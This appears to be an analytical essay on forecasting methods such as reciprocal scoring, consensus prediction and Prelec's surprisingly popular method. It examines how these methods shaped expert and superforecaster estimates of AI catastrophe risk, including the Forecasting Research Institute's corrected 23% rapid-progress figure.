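In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers they would soon know, such as the price of oil at the end of the month. They randomly divided participants into three groups, and 1,284 people remained after they removed careless ones. In the first group, the five people whose forecasts were closest to the real outcomes won $100 each. In the second, the prizes went to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the third, the prizes went to people chosen by lottery.

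On a standardized scale where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the third. On another measure, which also took into account how uncertain people said they were, the first group did slightly but significantly better than the second. So people forecast nearly as well when paid to match experts as when paid to be right. The experiment is less informative about cases where the experts are wrong, because participants had little reason to think that a panel of superforecasters was biased about the oil price.

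A second study came closer to the intended use. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies. The teams had no contact, but their rankings of the policies correlated at 0.83. Karger and colleagues find this encouraging, though two teams that read the same epidemiological models might agree even if the models were wrong.

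The forecasters also estimated how many people would die if policy didn't change. Their median was 280,000 for 2020, when nearly 379,000 people died, and about 110,000 for 2021, when almost 317,000 had died by the end of September. Agreement between the teams didn't guarantee accuracy. Of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey afterward, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. They put the difference at 15% on average, so conformity was common but fairly mild.

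### Why good predictors of others gave lower risks

The 2022 tournament used a safer version of reciprocal scoring for events after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Only those predictions counted toward the reciprocal score. Someone could give a 20% chance of extinction as her own view and predict that superforecasters would say 0.5% without lowering her score. Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that the tournament mostly relied on people giving their honest impressions, with a few incentives added. The scoring rule probably did little to push the estimates together.

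The forecasters who scored best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of AI risk. The top fifth of AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for all the AI experts. They put extinction by 2050 at 0.08%, compared with 1.1%. The top fifth of superforecasters put extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters.

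This is a reason to lower one's estimate if people who predict others well are also better at predicting events, and there is some evidence that they are. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes a study in which 175 people forecast 11 events. People whose forecasts were closer to the consensus on some of the events tended to be more accurate on the others, with a correlation of 0.44. In *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds*, 894 people made forecasts and predicted other people's. Scoring them against their peers identified the skilled forecasters more efficiently than scoring them against what happened.

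A single outcome depends heavily on luck. If a good forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, she gets a bad score for a sensible forecast. Scoring her against the average forecast of a good crowd, which might be 68%, is fairer.

A crowd is a fair standard only if it isn't biased, and the tournament had two crowds, superforecasters and experts, whose estimates of AI risk differed about eightfold. The superforecasters got better reciprocal scores because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so their advantage may show only that they know each other well.

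People also tend to assume that others think as they do. An expert who happened to agree with the superforecasters would have predicted their forecasts well without knowing any more about AI than her colleagues. This could explain the experts' estimates, but not those of the best superforecasters, which were far below their own group's median.

Carelessness might explain both, since a participant who is paying little attention may predict others badly and also type 1% for a risk she considers negligible. This would fit Atanasov and Himmelstein's report that scores based on the consensus were slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than strong ones. If so, the finding is a good reason to discount careless answers, but not to trust skeptics over well-informed people who are worried.

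The Forecasting Research Institute also found that accuracy on the tournament's first resolved questions was unrelated to how worried participants were. Reciprocal scores may still measure something useful about long-range forecasts, but so far they are weak evidence that the risk is low.

### The 23% chance of rapid progress

In 2025 the institute asked its expert panel to predict how the panel would later judge AI progress, then reported the result as a forecast of AI progress itself. The question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. Panelists estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, and the institute announced that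 the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post from November 2025, objects that a share of votes isn't a probability. A forecast that Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean he has a 55% chance of winning.

Predicting the consensus can lead to the same answer as predicting the event itself. Suppose forecasters were asked what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. The true share will be close to 0% or 100%. If the organizers score answers by squared error, as they did for the panel, someone who thinks an eruption has a 30% chance does best by answering 30%, because that is the average share she expects. But people can dispute whether AI progress was rapid much more easily than whether a volcano erupted.

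A blogger called titotal showed how much this matters. Imagine a panelist who thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it even if it isn't. The share she should predict is

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%

In his second example, the panel has 57 members, of whom 49 would choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 would if it isn't. With the same 23% chance of rapid progress, the expected number who choose "rapid" is 21.3, or 37% of the panel. He gives 20 people and 35%. If the organizers scored absolute errors instead of squared ones, the best answer would be the more likely of the two counts, which is 13, though he gives 11.

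Panelists with very different beliefs about AI could also all have answered 23%, if they had different expectations of how the panel would vote.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it if progress isn't rapid | Her probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

Also, some panelists probably did not answer the question as written. It was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and one superforecaster on the panel has admitted to answering the simpler question about progress itself. The 23% average is therefore probably a mixture of probabilities and predicted vote shares, in unknown proportions.

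By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report. It now says that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, who works at the institute and helped develop reciprocal scoring, defended the question itself. He asked titotal to imagine a panelist, Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Bob's own view is worthless, but the organizers can still learn something by asking him to predict the rest of the panel's answers, and can reward him if he is right. Karger also said that the report had five main findings, each with several kinds of support, and that the error did not affect them much.

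Karger is right that the question is easier to score than one about Bob's opinion. It also encourages conformity less than reciprocal scoring does, because the panelists of 2030 will have seen what happened. But the answer doesn't separate Bob's beliefs about AI from his beliefs about the panel. As titotal points out, someone who predicts 50% might think that rapid progress is as likely as not and that the panel will recognize it, or he might think that the panel will choose at random. titotal accepts that the rest of the report can stand, and suggests asking people for their own probability of each scenario as well as for a prediction about the panel.

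### Asking for both answers

When people give their own answer and also predict what others will answer, the difference between the two is informative. Drazen Prelec, a behavioral economist, developed ways to use it. One, the "surprisingly popular" method, chooses the answer that more people give than the group predicted.

Suppose 60% of a group think that Sydney is the capital of Australia and 40% correctly say Canberra. Those who say Sydney see no reason for doubt and expect only 10% of people to say Canberra. Those who say Canberra know that Sydney is a common mistake and expect 30% to agree with them. The average prediction for Canberra is 18%, but 40% chose it, so the method picks Canberra even though most people got it wrong. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that the method has been more accurate than competing methods on questions where the obvious answer is wrong.

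Bayesian truth serum, a related scheme devised by Prelec, pays people more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. This gives someone with an unusual opinion less reason to hide it. Karger and colleagues cite a study in which the scheme made people more honest in online surveys.

The "surprisingly popular" method works when the people who are right know something the others don't, and know that the others don't know it. On AI risk, both sides may believe this about themselves. The method can also favor a group just because outsiders underestimate its size. If a fifth of people belong to a sect that expects the world to end next year, and everyone else thinks only one person in a hundred does, the sect's answer will be surprisingly popular.

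Numerical estimates can reveal private information in a similar way. Suppose a published figure suggests a 5% risk of catastrophe, while the private evidence of a large group suggests 20% on average. If the two are equally precise and everyone is honest, the group's average estimate, on the log-odds scale, is 10%. But each person expects others to be closer to the published figure than she is, so their average prediction of the group's estimate is 7%. The gap between 7% and 10% shows that the private evidence points higher. In this model, an analyst can recover the 20% by adding twice the gap to the group's 10% estimate, with both measured in log-odds.

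Minimal pivoting, one of the methods Atanasov and Himmelstein list, relies on the same kind of gap. The 2022 tournament collected both numbers the method needs, so its organizers could try it on the extinction forecasts. They would have to assume that the participants' private errors were independent, which is doubtful for people who had read many of the same arguments.
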